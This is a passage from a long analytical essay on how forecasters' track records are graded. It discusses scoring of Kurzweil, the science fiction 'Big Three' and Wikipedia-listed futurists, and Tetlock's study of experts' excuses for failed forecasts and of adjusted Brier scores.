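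Luu applied the all-or-nothing rule. One item on his list is that people use personal computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. Luu accepted the books but failed the item, because "the prediction is an 'and' and not an 'or'". In the book, Kurzweil wrote that computers with a high-resolution display come in a range of sizes, from that of a ring or pin to that of a slim book. He marked this prediction essentially correct, citing e-book readers, a wrist computer and a music player not much larger than a credit card. He cited no ring with a high-resolution display, so Luu's mark is better if the claim includes the small end of the range. A grader who averaged over the four sizes would have given partial credit.

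### Where the volunteers disagreed

Armstrong published the average and standard deviation of the ratings for each 2019 statement. The standard deviation measures how much the graders disagreed. On this scale it is 0 if everyone agrees, 1.4 if all five ratings are equally common, and 2 if half the graders say "true" and half say "false". The average standard deviation over the 105 statements was 0.97. The graders were unanimous on five statements, all of which they marked false. Most of these concerned virtual reality, such as a fully convincing artificial sense of touch.

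Graders disagreed most, with a spread of 1.7, about the statement that computation was everywhere, so that it was rarely an issue if a student didn't have a computer. For the spread to be that wide, most graders must have chosen one end of the scale or the other. Armstrong suggested that they had different ideas of "everywhere" and "rarely an issue", or of whose issue it was. A grader thinking of an American university could mark the statement true, while one thinking of schools in poor countries could mark it false. Luu had the same difficulty with Wikipedia's version, in which all students have access to computers. He marked it wrong but noted that it was true in some places.

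The spread was 1.6 on a statement that electronic devices had fully replaced rotating memories, such as hard disks, and other electromechanical computing devices. Armstrong thought this plainly false, but suspected that the word "fully" had caused the disagreement. In 2019 phones and most light laptops had no spinning disks, but data centres still stored much of their data on them. People who considered only the devices they owned would have seen that spinning disks were almost completely replaced.

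Another statement drew the most "cannot decide" ratings. It was that people now fully recognised that the brain has many specialised regions, each with its own pattern of connections. A reader objected that anatomists had known roughly this for a century or more, so it was hardly a prediction. The surrounding passage suggests that Kurzweil was setting the scene, but Armstrong had extracted everything phrased as a prediction. He had also told the graders to ignore how trivial a statement was. This kept hindsight about what had been obvious out of the ratings, but it meant that safe statements counted as much as bold ones.

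The 52% "false" is a share of the ratings, not of the statements. Luu objected to adding up the ratings and instead averaged them for each statement. Only 3 of the 105 averages round to "true", so he puts Kurzweil's accuracy at perhaps 3%. However, averaging pulls every disputed statement towards the middle. If 29 of 34 graders mark a statement true and five mark it false, the average is 54/34, or 1.59, which rounds to "weakly true" even though 85% of the graders called it true. Averaging also reduces "false" from 52% to 30%, since only 32 statements average 4.5 or more, and a defender of Kurzweil could quote that figure.

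Luu also complained that graders had skipped statements at will, which could distort the totals. This hardly matters for 2019, because the 24 people who rated every statement supplied about 82% of the ratings, and excluding the four who had skipped around left the results unchanged to two significant figures. The complaint is stronger for 2009, when each statement got only about three ratings and just two people rated more than half the list. The results from the two groups of volunteers who graded the 2009 statements were also 12 points apart, which suggests that the totals depend on who volunteers.

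Volunteers may also lack the technical knowledge that the expert panels had. The commenter who gave 10 to 20% was about to mark one prediction false until a newspaper article linked by Armstrong showed that the systems existed. Another reader proposed a check for people's tendency to agree with whatever they read. Some graders would see "Technology X will be ubiquitous" and others "Technology X will not be ubiquitous". If the percentages agreeing with each version added up to more than 100%, the excess would show how much of a score came from this tendency.

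### Loopholes and near misses

A prediction cannot earn credit for foresight on a reading that was already true when it was made. Rennie complains in IEEE Spectrum that most of Kurzweil's predictions have "so many loopholes that they border on the unfalsifiable". His leading example is a 2005 talk in which Kurzweil said that computers would disappear by 2010, becoming small enough to embed in clothing and the environment. Taken literally, this was false. If it only meant that phones and other small devices would take over some of the work of computers, it was true, but such devices were already on sale in 2005. Luu makes the same objection to the prediction that people would use displays built into eyeglasses. Kurzweil defended it by saying that he had never called such displays common, but pilots were already using head-mounted displays in 1999.

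Kurzweil has replied to his critics several times. In 2012 a Forbes writer, Alex Knapp, called the 2009 predictions mostly inaccurate. Kurzweil's reply, in 33rd Square's *Ray Kurzweil Defends His Predictions* (2012), called the headline "blatantly inaccurate" and referred readers to his report on all 147. In that report he had already accused critics of selection bias, citing one who listed five false predictions and three accurate ones and left out almost all the rest. He has a point, because the blogger who received the count of 108 had picked out seven predictions that looked wrong, and seven failures out of 147 would still leave 95% correct.

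Armstrong's trial run avoids this problem because he chose the ten paragraphs at random. He also used them to estimate Kurzweil's success rate, starting from the assumption that every rate was equally likely. His average estimate was about 54%, with only about a 1% chance that the true rate was 86% or more. Changing two doubtful paragraphs in Kurzweil's favour raised that chance to about 6%. But the calculation accounts only for chance in which paragraphs were selected, and assumes that Armstrong marked them correctly. The commenter who marked the same ten paragraphs more strictly would have got a much lower estimate.

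Kurzweil defends near misses using his $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. In a film Kurzweil made, the computer fails in 2029 and passes in 2033. He grants that Kapor would then win the money, but argues that his own vision would still be "essentially correct", because his critics say he is wrong by decades or centuries. A result in 2033 would indeed heavily favour Kurzweil over someone who expects centuries. The argument is weaker for ten-year predictions about technology that most people expected sooner or later, because the date is most of what the forecaster adds. Kurzweil himself says he took up forecasting because inventions usually fail through bad timing.

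In October 2010, Kurzweil also gave himself credit for events that had not happened yet. He marked as essentially correct his prediction that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. He counted the devices on a person's desk to get close to a dozen, and he expected to pass that number soon because processors were gaining cores, each of which he counted as a computer.

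Grading at a later date helps almost any list like Kurzweil's, because most of the predictions stay true once they have come true. Luu failed the prediction that computers would be making their own art and music in all fields by 2019. Such programs are common in 2026, so the prediction would probably pass if it were graded against the world of that year. Two other predictions, that most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely, came true for a while in 2020 because of the pandemic. Armstrong had told his graders to judge the world as it was in 2019, so the pandemic didn't affect the score.

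### Whether vagueness raises or lowers a score

A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* argued that vague wording could also lower Kurzweil's score, whereas Rennie assumes it helps him. Readers who mistake his meaning grade a claim he never made, and most random claims about the future are false. Suppose 60% of what he meant came true, but readers misunderstood a third of his statements, and these misreadings had only a 20% chance of being true. His score would fall from 60% to about 47%.

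Vagueness raises a score only if the grader considers the outcome when choosing a reading. Suppose a passage has three possible readings, each with an independent 40% chance of coming true. A grader who picks one at random will pass the passage 40% of the time. One who accepts any reading that came true will pass it 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³), and one who requires all three to come true will pass it only 6% of the time. Vagueness therefore gives friendly graders more room to raise a score and hostile graders more room to lower it.

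Kurzweil may have given himself a higher score because he knew what he had meant and so didn't misread his own predictions. Armstrong read Kurzweil's report after finishing his own trial and found that Kurzweil had resolved nearly every ambiguous clause in his own favour. Armstrong could not tell whether Kurzweil was twisting the predictions, had fallen for hindsight bias, or had meant something different from what he wrote.

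Kurzweil predicted that personal computers would commonly be "embedded in clothing and jewelry", and marked this correct partly because people carried phones and music players in their pockets. He even cited a jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. This looks like hindsight reinterpretation, because few readers in 1999 would have taken "embedded" to mean "in a pocket", and people already carried mobile phones that way. He is more persuasive about his prediction that most portable computers would not have keyboards. The full passage refers to devices that make phone calls, access the Web and give directions, which describes a smartphone fairly well. A grader who saw only the sentence about keyboards would probably think of laptops and mark it false, as one of his critics did.

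## Science fiction writers and futurists: choosing whose predictions to grade

Kurzweil was already famous for his predictions when people began grading them, so his scores cannot show how well people in general foresee technology. In 2022, two projects tried to choose forecasters without considering whose predictions had come true, and they reached opposite conclusions.

In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), Holden Karnofsky answered the economist Tyler Cowen, who had asked how well past thinkers in general had predicted the future, not just those famous for getting big things right. Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy and had argued ten years earlier that AI would be a tool, asked the forecasting consultancy Arb Research to score Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" science fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century. He thought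 their record looked fine. Leech (2022) concluded in Arb's report, *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, that they "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

The other project was the study in which Luu scored Kurzweil at 7%. Luu took the names from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that all of them had poor records.

### Two ways of choosing people

Karnofsky vaguely remembered the phrase "the Big Three of science fiction", searched for it and took the names that came up. He glanced at their predictions to check that they were relevant, but says he did not consider and reject any other writers. Arb left out the fiction that had made the three famous. That was fair to them, since science fiction writers, according to the SF Encyclopedia, seldom think of themselves as prophets and usually describe what could happen rather than what will.

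This method may still favour good forecasters. One reader pointed out that critics and fans decide decades later which writers are classics, and that they are less likely to choose a writer whose imagined future has come to look ridiculous.

Wikipedia's list has the opposite problem, because it names people known for making predictions, and bold forecasters may attract more attention than accurate ones. Luu also had to drop six of the fourteen people. For example, he found little besides song lyrics from the musician Laurie Anderson, and the physicist Stephen Hawking's statements were mostly advice or about the distant future. Luu could calculate a meaningful accuracy rate for only three of the remaining eight.

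Both verdicts could therefore be right. People who thought about the future alongside other work may have predicted it tolerably well, while those who became known for their predictions did badly.

### What Arb counted

Arb spent about eight weeks on the project. It collected 475 files of books, essays and interviews, about a third of the three writers' nonfiction, and searched them for predictions by computer and by hand. Contractors marked each prediction as right, wrong, or ambiguous/near miss. They also rated its difficulty from 1 to 5, where 1 meant the thing was already generally known, 3 meant it was speculative but in line with a trend, and 5 meant there was no trend to go on.

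Karnofsky's figures cover predictions about events at least 30 years away. His percentages leave out ambiguous cases and near misses, so the second column below recalculates them with those cases counted as wrong.

| Writer | All predictions | All, with ambiguous and near misses counted as wrong | Technology only | Difficulty 4 or 5 | Technology, difficulty 4 or 5, with a definite date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
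| Asimov | 44% (23 of 52) | 35% (23 of 66) | 73% (11 of 15) | 48% (10 of 21) | 83% (5 of 6) |
| Clarke | 47% (129 of 277) | 40% (129 of 325) | 51% (85 of 167) | 58% (14 of 24) | 55% (6 of 11) |
| Heinlein | 32% (19 of 60) | 28% (19 of 67) | 41% (14 of 34) | 6% (1 of 17) | 0% (0 of 1) |

Heinlein comes last in every column, but Asimov and Clarke swap places depending on which predictions count. Karnofsky preferred Asimov because his correct predictions were more detailed and less obvious. In 1964, for example, Asimov wrote that by 2014 only uncrewed ships would have landed on Mars, though a crewed expedition would be in the works. He also expected people to read documents and books on their phone screens. But he wrongly predicted, also in 1964, that ground vehicles would travel a foot or two above the ground.

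All three writers were better at predicting what technology could do than how it would interact with the economy or culture. Subtracting the technology column from the first column leaves the other predictions, of which Asimov got 32% right, Clarke 40% and Heinlein 19%. Wise found a similar difference in American predictions from 1890 to 1940.

Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb gave each one the average time horizon of its author's dated predictions. Around 1960 Clarke wrote that the time would "certainly come" when surgeons could operate on patients a world away. Arb set the date for this at 1997 and marked it wrong, noting that remote surgery is rare. But Clarke had named no year, so "not yet due" would have been a fairer grade.

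The difficulty ratings are also uncertain, because hindsight bias may have made correct predictions look too easy. Karnofsky had picked out Clarke's prediction that satellites would let people contact friends anywhere on Earth without knowing their location. While Karnofsky was writing, the prediction's difficulty rating fell to 3, which removed it from the last column, and he disagreed with the change.

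A writer's score can also depend on which of his works the grader finds. Karnofsky was impressed that Heinlein had expected people to still be looking for a cure for the common cold in 2000, until he found another text in which Heinlein said that medicine would conquer the cold. If an author makes two contradictory statements in different texts, and a grader reads a random third of his work, the grader has a 4/9 chance of finding exactly one of the statements and a 1/9 chance of finding both.

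### What Luu counted

Luu graded statements "as written" and worked through books from the beginning to avoid picking out the worst parts.

| Futurist | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil | Wikipedia's list of his predictions | 7% (4 of 59) |
| Michio Kaku, physicist | First part of *Visions* (1997) | 3% |
| Patrick Dixon, business writer | Introduction and first chapter of *Futurewise* (1998) | 10% (8 of 79) |
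| John Naisbitt, trend analyst | Part of *Megatrends* (1982) | Too vague to score; the one concrete prediction was wrong |
| Alvin Toffler, writer | *Future Shock* (1970) | Mostly too vague to score |
| Gerard O'Neill, physicist | Two books from the early 1980s | Mostly not yet due; none of the rest right |
| Jacque Fresco, designer | *Looking Forward* (1969) | Mostly not yet due; none of the rest right |
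| Buckminster Fuller, designer | One interview | Too few to rate; none right |

Kaku's 3% comes from a very small sample. Luu gave one of Kaku's predictions half credit and says that full credit would have raised the score to 6%, which implies that Luu scored about 17 predictions and gave no other credit.

Luu left out Kaku's many statements that something "may" happen because they are true whether or not it does. For example, Kaku said that many cancers may become curable without surgery or chemotherapy. Including such statements can raise a score substantially. If a grader counted five of them as correct, Kaku would have 5.5 out of 22, or 25%.

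One reader was at first annoyed that Luu criticised futurists for being too certain but refused to grade their less certain predictions. The reader later decided that these positions were compatible, because a prediction that something "may" happen cannot be graded well without a probability. Excluding such predictions should also have helped Kaku. If he said "may" when he was unsure and "will" when he was confident, Luu graded the predictions Kaku was most likely to get right.

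Toffler told readers of *Future Shock* to read every "will" as "probably will". A grader can reasonably take this to mean he expected more than half of his predictions to come true.

Luu did not always grade predictions by their literal wording. Kaku wrote that by 2020 people would talk to their appliances and the appliances would answer. Some people did so by then. Luu called the prediction "directionally pretty good" but marked it wrong because the book implied that such appliances would be everywhere.

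Dixon predicted that thousands of amateurs would broadcast over the internet from their bedrooms, and Luu marked this wrong because far more people did. Yet Luu marked Dixon right for predicting that digital cameras would rival film by 2020, though they did so much earlier. Grading the two predictions the same way would change Dixon's score only slightly, from 8 out of 79 to 9 or 7.

Naisbitt is a harder case. He claimed to find trends by analysing local newspapers, reasoning that their space for news is fixed, so a new concern has to push out an old one. One of his chapters described a shift from an industrial society to an information society. Luu thought Naisbitt's predictions were more accurate in their general direction than those of almost everyone else on the list. But the only concrete prediction Luu found was that by 2000 a home computer with its printer, monitor and modem would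 cost about as much as a household's telephone, radio, recorder and television. Luu roughly estimated that price at $535 in 2000 dollars, which was too low for such a computer.

Naisbitt scores 0% on that prediction, although a reader in 1982 might have learned more from him than from Dixon. Luu declined to compare the two kinds of result because it is much easier to make a vague prediction sound right than to get a precise one right. A grader would need to know how many other people in 1982 already expected an information society before giving Naisbitt credit for the general direction.

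### Right for the wrong reason

Dixon predicted that software would always contain bugs. He was right, but he thought this was because a new generation of computers arrived in less than 20 months, so programmers would have to rewrite their programs before they had fixed them. Luu replies that this causes hardly any bugs.

Dixon was also right that people working at home would back up their data online. He reasoned that a hard disk held at least 2 gigabytes and a floppy disk less than 2 megabytes, so a backup would take more than a thousand floppies. But in 1998 people could already use tape or 100-megabyte Zip disks, 20 of which would hold 2 gigabytes. Online backup became popular mostly because it was more convenient.

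Luu gave Dixon credit for both predictions, and for expecting flat-rate long-distance calls, where his reasoning was also wrong. Without these three he would have 5 out of 79, or about 6%. Removing them would be too harsh if we only want to know whether the events happened, but Dixon's reasons matter a great deal in deciding whether to trust his next prediction. Falling prices also led him to conclude that most households in rich countries would have several telephone lines by 2005.

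Dixon may have had a good sense of where things were going and explained it badly. Luu considers this possibility but thinks someone who doesn't understand what drives a trend can foresee its speed only by luck. That is too strong as a general rule, because a person with good intuition and poor explanations could still beat a baseline over many predictions, though Dixon's score doesn't suggest that he did.

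### Fuller and Bitcoin

Some people say that Buckminster Fuller, best known for popularising the geodesic dome, foresaw Bitcoin, the digital currency launched in 2009. They reason that he predicted a system of wealth based on energy, and computers use a great deal of energy to create bitcoins.

In the interview this claim comes from, Fuller actually predicted a realistic way of accounting for wealth. He thought wealth was really energy, which cannot be destroyed, so wealth would not deteriorate or get lost. It could only grow, because people learn something from every experiment. He also predicted that the whole world would become successful. Bitcoin has almost none of these properties. Owners can lose their coins for good by losing a password, and it has not made everyone rich.

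The claim holds only if we keep the words "wealth", "energy" and "accounting" and ignore the rest of the prediction. The shortened version is much easier to fulfil, and people can search decades of inventions for a match. If it had a 2% chance of matching any one invention, it would have about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of matching at least one of 100.

This fragment leaves out Fuller's other predictions. In the same interview, he said it would be possible to send people by radio, because atoms and radio waves both have frequencies.

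### Luu's criticisms and the replies

In an appendix, Luu accuses Karnofsky of repeatedly "rounding up". One complaint is that Karnofsky's percentages leave out near misses, which Luu would count as misses. In the table above, counting everything in the near-miss category as a miss would lower the scores by 3 to 9 points. The true effect is smaller, because that category also includes ambiguous predictions, which Luu would leave out too. A reader replied that predicting an unlikely event for 2010 when it happens in 2011 is a very different mistake from predicting one for 1965 that still hasn't happened. That is a good reason to report near misses separately, as Karnofsky did in his tables.

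Luu also objects that some of the statements Arb marked as unambiguously right were not predictions. One was a series of questions about whether computers would make professional sport less interesting. Another was the writer's hope that technology would help reverse environmental damage by 2019. Luu is right about these. No outcome could have made the questions false, so they should not have raised anyone's score.

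Arb expected mistakes in its scoring and offered readers $5 for each entry they persuaded it to correct. It had marked as correct Heinlein's prediction that an electronic brain would control all aircraft across a continent. When a reader challenged this, Arb's data collector agreed that it was a mistake and changed the score to "ambiguous", though the reader thought the prediction was simply wrong.

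They disagreed about another line of Heinlein's, "Interplanetary travel is waiting at your front door", which he said would be ours when we paid for it. The collector took this as a failed forecast of commercial space travel. The reader thought Heinlein meant that engineers could achieve it if someone funded them, which would make the prediction conditional. The collector did agree with the reader that most of the entries were far vaguer than a modern forecasting question.

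Luu thinks this vagueness undermines Karnofsky's use of the scores. Karnofsky wanted to know whether to take seriously forecasts that AI will transform the world this century. He argued that the people making these forecasts had stated probabilities and had worked much harder than the novelists, who had done fine. Luu replies that a 50% success rate on vague predictions cannot show how often precise ones will succeed, and that adding probabilities to a weak analysis doesn't make it accurate.

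Karnofsky had already conceded part of this. He wrote that there was no clear benchmark for "fine", and gave examples so that readers could judge. He also chose not to ask how confident the three writers were, because he considered overconfidence a separate question from whether they could make interesting predictions that came true. That distinction addresses the criticism that old forecasters were overconfident, but not that their predictions were too vague to compare with modern ones.

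### Predictors chosen because they were right

Luu found no good forecasters on Wikipedia's list, so he added some from memory to see what they did differently, and admits that this could introduce several biases. One was Steve Yegge, a programmer who in 2004 made nine predictions about computing. Another was the economist Bryan Caplan, who reported winning all 23 of his bets. The third was Microsoft's leadership in the 1990s, whose internal memos became public through a legal case against the company.

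Luu concluded that these people did well because they knew their subjects deeply and learned from their mistakes, which broadly agrees with the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting. But anyone who looks for successful forecasters will find some who were lucky. If a thousand people each guessed the results of nine coin tosses, about 20 would get at least eight right.

Luu answers that Yegge stayed accurate after Luu first noticed him. This is the right kind of check, because someone who had only been lucky should become less accurate over time, but Luu only sampled Yegge's other writings. The Microsoft example is weaker because the period Luu covers ends in 1997, and a longer one would have made Microsoft's leaders look less reliable. Steve Ballmer, who later ran the company, said the iPhone had no chance of winning a significant share of the market, although by Luu's account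 his information was as good as his predecessors'.

Caplan's perfect record depends on which bets he accepted. He mostly waited for other people to make extreme claims and then bet against them. For example, he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and won by a month. As Luu observes, this method will never produce an early forecast of a major change, and the dispute over the form of AI is about such a change.

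Luu also used different rules for the successful forecasters. Yegge scored 4.5 out of 9, or 50%, when Luu graded him as strictly as the futurists. When Luu gave credit for being right about the general direction, Yegge's score on the same predictions rose to between 7 and 8, or 78% to 89%. Luu judged the Microsoft memos only in this more generous way, because they contained no dated predictions.

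The gap between the novelists' 32% to 47% and the futurists' 3% to 10% therefore doesn't measure how much better the novelists were. Some of it probably reflects a real difference in accuracy, since Luu grants that the novelists would still score significantly higher if near misses counted against them. Measuring that difference would require grading both groups by the same rules. Spicer (2025), in *Who's track record of AI predictions would you like to see evaluated?*, reported promising early results from automating parts of Arb's method, which could make it practical to score many more people the same way.

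## How experts explained missed forecasts in Tetlock's study

Luu and Karnofsky disagreed about near misses, but the forecasters they graded took no part in that argument. By contrast, over almost twenty years, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected political and economic forecasts from experts, asked them to explain the ones that had failed, and recalculated their scores to see how much difference the explanations made. He published the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*.

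### What the experts forecast

The study covered 284 experts and about 29,000 predictions, according to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014). The topics included the stability of multi-ethnic states, the growth of emerging markets and the risk of war between states.

Tetlock usually offered three possible outcomes for each question. Jason Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, gives two examples. A government might lose ground, keep its position or strengthen it at the next election, and a country's economy might grow by less than 1.75%, by 1.75% to 3.25%, or by more than 3.25%. Experts rated each outcome from 0 to 10, with the three ratings adding up to 10, so a rating of 7 meant a probability of 70%. Tetlock fixed the boundaries in advance, so nobody could argue later about what "slow growth" had meant.

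Tetlock compared the experts with several baselines. The simplest gave the three outcomes equal probability, equivalent to a chimpanzee throwing darts. Others extrapolated from the past, for example by setting each outcome's probability to its past frequency. Steve LeCompte's review, also titled *Expert Political Judgment*, reports that the average expert barely beat the equal-probability baseline, matched or beat some simple rules, and did much worse than the better statistical models. Experts did no better than professionals forecasting outside their own field. They gave too much probability to change and too little to the status quo.

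Many people took this to mean that expertise is worthless. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, which introduces a debate on the subject, calls experts "terrible" at prediction. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) object in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts had done. The experts had trouble beating forecasts based on past frequencies for changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators, but Tetlock's book did not show that random guessing would have done as well.

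Some experts were also consistently better than others. *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, the book's opening chapter, divides them into hedgehogs and foxes, terms from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs "know one big thing" and explain events using a single tradition, while foxes "know many little things" and accept ambiguity and contradiction. Foxes forecast more accurately, and this difference in style mattered far more than whether an expert was on the left or the right. Hedgehogs therefore had more failures to explain, and Tetlock could ask whether accepting their explanations would raise their scores to the foxes' level.

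### Seven defences

LeCompte lists seven defences that experts used when their forecasts failed. In the table below, the examples about market reforms, the coalition and the lost election are invented, and the others come from Tetlock's work.

| Defence | Example |
|---|---|
| The conditions were not met | An economist predicts that drastic market reforms will bring growth. When growth doesn't come, the economist says that the government never carried out the reforms in full. |
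| Something unforeseeable intervened | An expert predicts that a coalition will survive, and then an assassin kills its leader. |
| It almost happened | Experts who in 1988 had expected the Soviet Communist Party to become more authoritarian said that the hardliners' coup of 1991 had nearly succeeded. |
| It will happen later | When nobody found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq after the 2003 invasion, some supporters of the war said that searchers would still find them. |
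| Politics is too unpredictable | Experts who had begun the study confident in their abilities ended it sounding like sceptics about all forecasting. |
| It was the right mistake | Other supporters of the war said that it had been prudent to overestimate Saddam Hussein's arsenal. |
| The unlikely outcome happened | An expert gives a government a 90% chance of re-election. It loses, and the expert points out that 10% is not zero. |

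Experts could also dispute the facts. Some supporters of the Iraq war said Saddam's party had moved the weapons to Syria, which would make their prediction right. Others could say they had never tried to be accurate, only to influence opinion or get reporters' attention. LeCompte notes that this motive was unrelated to accuracy or to whether an expert was a hedgehog or a fox.

Tetlock became interested in these explanations partly because of failed forecasts about the Soviet Union in the 1980s. In *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, he recalls that American liberals feared President Reagan was pushing the Soviet leadership back towards Stalinism, while conservatives thought the Soviet system would not change. Nobody expected reforms as radical as Mikhail Gorbachev's, yet almost everyone felt they had been right in some way. Conservatives, for instance, said that American pressure had forced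 the Soviets to transform, which may be a good explanation of the reforms but is not what they had predicted.

Any of the seven defences can be correct, and Tetlock warned against treating them all as bias, but the way experts used them gives reason for suspicion. According to LeCompte, experts whose forecasts came true tended to credit their shrewdness, while those whose forecasts failed said they had been close, unlucky or still really right. Hedgehogs relied on the defences more than foxes did, and the more confident experts had been in a failed forecast, the more likely they were to defend it. Experts who did not defend their failures tended to become less confident in their views afterwards, while those who defended them strongly tended not to.

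Tetlock measured how much experts changed their minds against a standard they had set themselves. He had asked them beforehand how likely each outcome was if their own view of the situation was right, and how likely if a rival view was right. Those answers give a likelihood ratio, which determines how much an expert's confidence should change. After a failed forecast, hedgehogs made only 19% of the required change and foxes made 59%. If a failure should have lowered an expert's confidence in a theory from 75% to 45%, for example, a hedgehog would still be about 69% confident and a fox about 57%. After a successful forecast, hedgehogs made 80% of the required change and foxes 60%. Foxes therefore made about the same share of the required change whether they had been right or wrong, while hedgehogs made about four times as large a share when they had been right.

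Some experts needed no defence because they no longer remembered being wrong. Collins writes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that many claimed to have given the actual outcome a higher probability than they had. Fischhoff and Beyth found the same kind of hindsight bias among students, but Tetlock's experts were professionals recalling forecasts in their own field. They also remembered their rivals' forecasts as worse than they had been. Hedgehogs were more prone to these errors than foxes, and one hedgehog suggested that hindsight bias might be useful because it unclutters the mind.

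### Changing the scores to be fair

Some of the defences amount to complaints about the scoring. In the ordinary Brier score, (*f* − *x*)², *f* is the forecast probability and *x* is the outcome, 1 or 0. An expert might object that the question was unusually hard, that one kind of error matters more than another, that the grader recorded the wrong outcome, or that *x* should be between 0 and 1. Tetlock tried adjusting the score for each objection.

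A standard way to adjust for difficulty is to compare a forecaster's score *B* with *B*₀, the score from always forecasting the base rate (how often such events occur). The formula is 1 − *B*/*B*₀, so 0 means no better than the base rate and 1 means perfect. If the base rate is *b*, then *B*₀ is *b*(1 − *b*), which is 0.25 for an event that happens half the time but only 0.09 for one that happens a tenth of the time. A score of 0.08 is therefore impressive in the first case but ordinary in the second.

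This adjustment can change how we interpret a result. Tetlock and colleagues graded forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, and forecasts made in 1997 about which borders would change. After adjustment, non-experts were about equally skilful at both subjects, scoring 0.25 on nuclear weapons and 0.28 on borders. Their average Brier scores before adjustment, 0.057 and 0.092, make them appear much better on nuclear weapons, but the base rate alone would have scored about 0.076 on nuclear weapons and 0.128 on borders. Experts on nuclear proliferation had an adjusted score of 0.56 on their subject, while experts on borders scored only 0.24 on theirs.

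In the 2005 study, adjusting for difficulty improved the scores of both hedgehogs and foxes, but hedgehogs still did worse. *An IRT forecasting model* (Bo, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) proposed a more elaborate method that estimates each forecaster's expertise while accounting for how hard each question is and how well it separates good forecasters from bad ones.

An expert who says "it was the right mistake" thinks a false alarm is less serious than a missed threat. A grader can allow for this by multiplying the squared error by a weight, *a*, when the event did not happen and by a different weight, *m*, when it did. If misses are four times as serious as false alarms, *a* can be 1 and *m* can be 4.

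However, these weights also change the probability a forecaster should announce. A forecaster who believes an event has probability *q* gets the best expected score by announcing *mq*/(*mq* + *a*(1 − *q*)). With the weights above, someone who believes a threat has a 20% chance of being real should announce 50%. A reader who doesn't know about the weights will then think the danger is much greater than the forecaster does. The ordinary Brier score avoids this problem, which is partly why Tetlock and colleagues favour it.

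Hedgehogs scored worse than foxes under every reasonable weighting. One reason may be that the hedgehogs included both extreme optimists, who expected too much change for the better, and extreme pessimists, who expected too much change for the worse. Allowing for the pessimists' fear of missing a threat does not improve the optimists' scores. Tetlock also tried giving experts extra credit for correct forecasts of 0% or 100%. Hedgehogs made such forecasts more often, but they were wrong too often for any reasonable bonus to make up the difference.

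When experts disputed an outcome, the grader changed *x*, the recorded outcome, from 0 to 1 or the reverse and recalculated the scores. Hedgehogs and foxes disputed outcomes about equally often, so this did not help the hedgehogs catch up with the foxes.

The later study ran such checks on disputed outcomes. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 but did not openly become a nuclear power until its 1998 tests. A critic could argue that it was already one by 1993, so Tetlock and colleagues rescored the five-year forecasts from 1988 on that basis. The averages stayed at 0.02 for experts and 0.03 for non-experts. When they counted the disputed border between China and India as having changed, the 25-year border scores worsened from 0.15 to 0.17, by roughly the same amount for both groups. Neither dispute had to be settled, because the comparison between experts and non-experts came out the same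 either way.

For events that almost happened, Tetlock used what he called a fuzzy-set adjustment, which treats an event as having partly happened. The grader replaces the outcome *x*, normally 0 or 1, with a number *v* between 0 and 1, and the score becomes (*f* − *v*)².

If an expert gives an event a probability of 0.9 and it does not happen, the squared error is (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. If the grader decides the event almost happened and counts it as 0.3, the error falls to (0.9 − 0.3)² = 0.36, less than half the original. The table compares this expert with two others who were less confident in the event.

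| Forecast | Error if the event counts as 0 | Error if it counts as 0.3 | Error if it counts as 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.42 |

If only the boldest expert asks for near-miss credit and only that expert gets it, the forecasts of 0.9 and 0.6 tie at a score of 0.36. If the grader gives everyone the same credit, the score for the 0.6 forecast also improves and stays ahead. The two then tie only if the grader counts the event as 0.75, which means treating something that did not happen as having mostly happened. At that value, the expert who rightly called the event unlikely has by far the worst score.

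Near-miss credit was the only adjustment that helped hedgehogs catch up, since they had more misses to excuse. But LeCompte reports that closing the gap completely took "implausibly large adjustments". The arithmetic above suggests why. Near-miss credit can greatly reduce the penalty for overconfidence, but can't remove it unless the grader stops distinguishing between what happened and what didn't.

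### Who decides what almost happened

Near-miss credit requires someone to judge how close an event came to happening, and people with different theories judge this differently. In 1997 Tetlock asked 34 forecasters whether nuclear deterrence was fragile or robust, and how often the United States and the Soviet Union had come very close to nuclear war. Forecasters who thought deterrence was more fragile tended to see more close calls, with a correlation of 0.79. A panel of people who worry about nuclear war would therefore give much more near-miss credit to a failed prediction of war than a panel of people who trust deterrence would.

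A grader who chooses which near misses to count as events can often choose which group scores better, because counting an event favors the group that gave it the higher probability. Experts on proliferation gave nuclear war an average probability of 5% for the ten years from 1997, while non-experts gave it 13%. No war occurred, so the experts scored better on their 10- and 25-year forecasts, with 0.01 against 0.06 (lower is better). When Tetlock and colleagues recalculated the scores as though a war had broken out before 2007, the experts did worse, with 0.85 against 0.73.

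To limit that freedom, Tetlock and colleagues consulted other researchers in 2022 and rated the plausibility of various alternative histories. Only one, in which Iran had acquired nuclear weapons, seemed at least moderately plausible. Counting Iran as a nuclear state from 2008 slightly increased the proliferation experts' lead over non-experts, from 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. When the team imagined an arms race in which Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya also acquired nuclear weapons, the lead was still 0.36. Only four of the 13 forecasters in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 counted as proliferation experts, so these figures rest on few people. But the method is a good one, because showing that a result holds under several alternative histories is more convincing than picking one and awarding credit for it.

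### When a defence is legitimate

The "conditions" defence is stronger if the original forecast stated the condition. An economist who wrote "if the government carries out these reforms, growth will follow" can fairly call the forecast untested if the reforms never happened. If the economist simply predicted growth, that forecast already included a view on whether the government would act.

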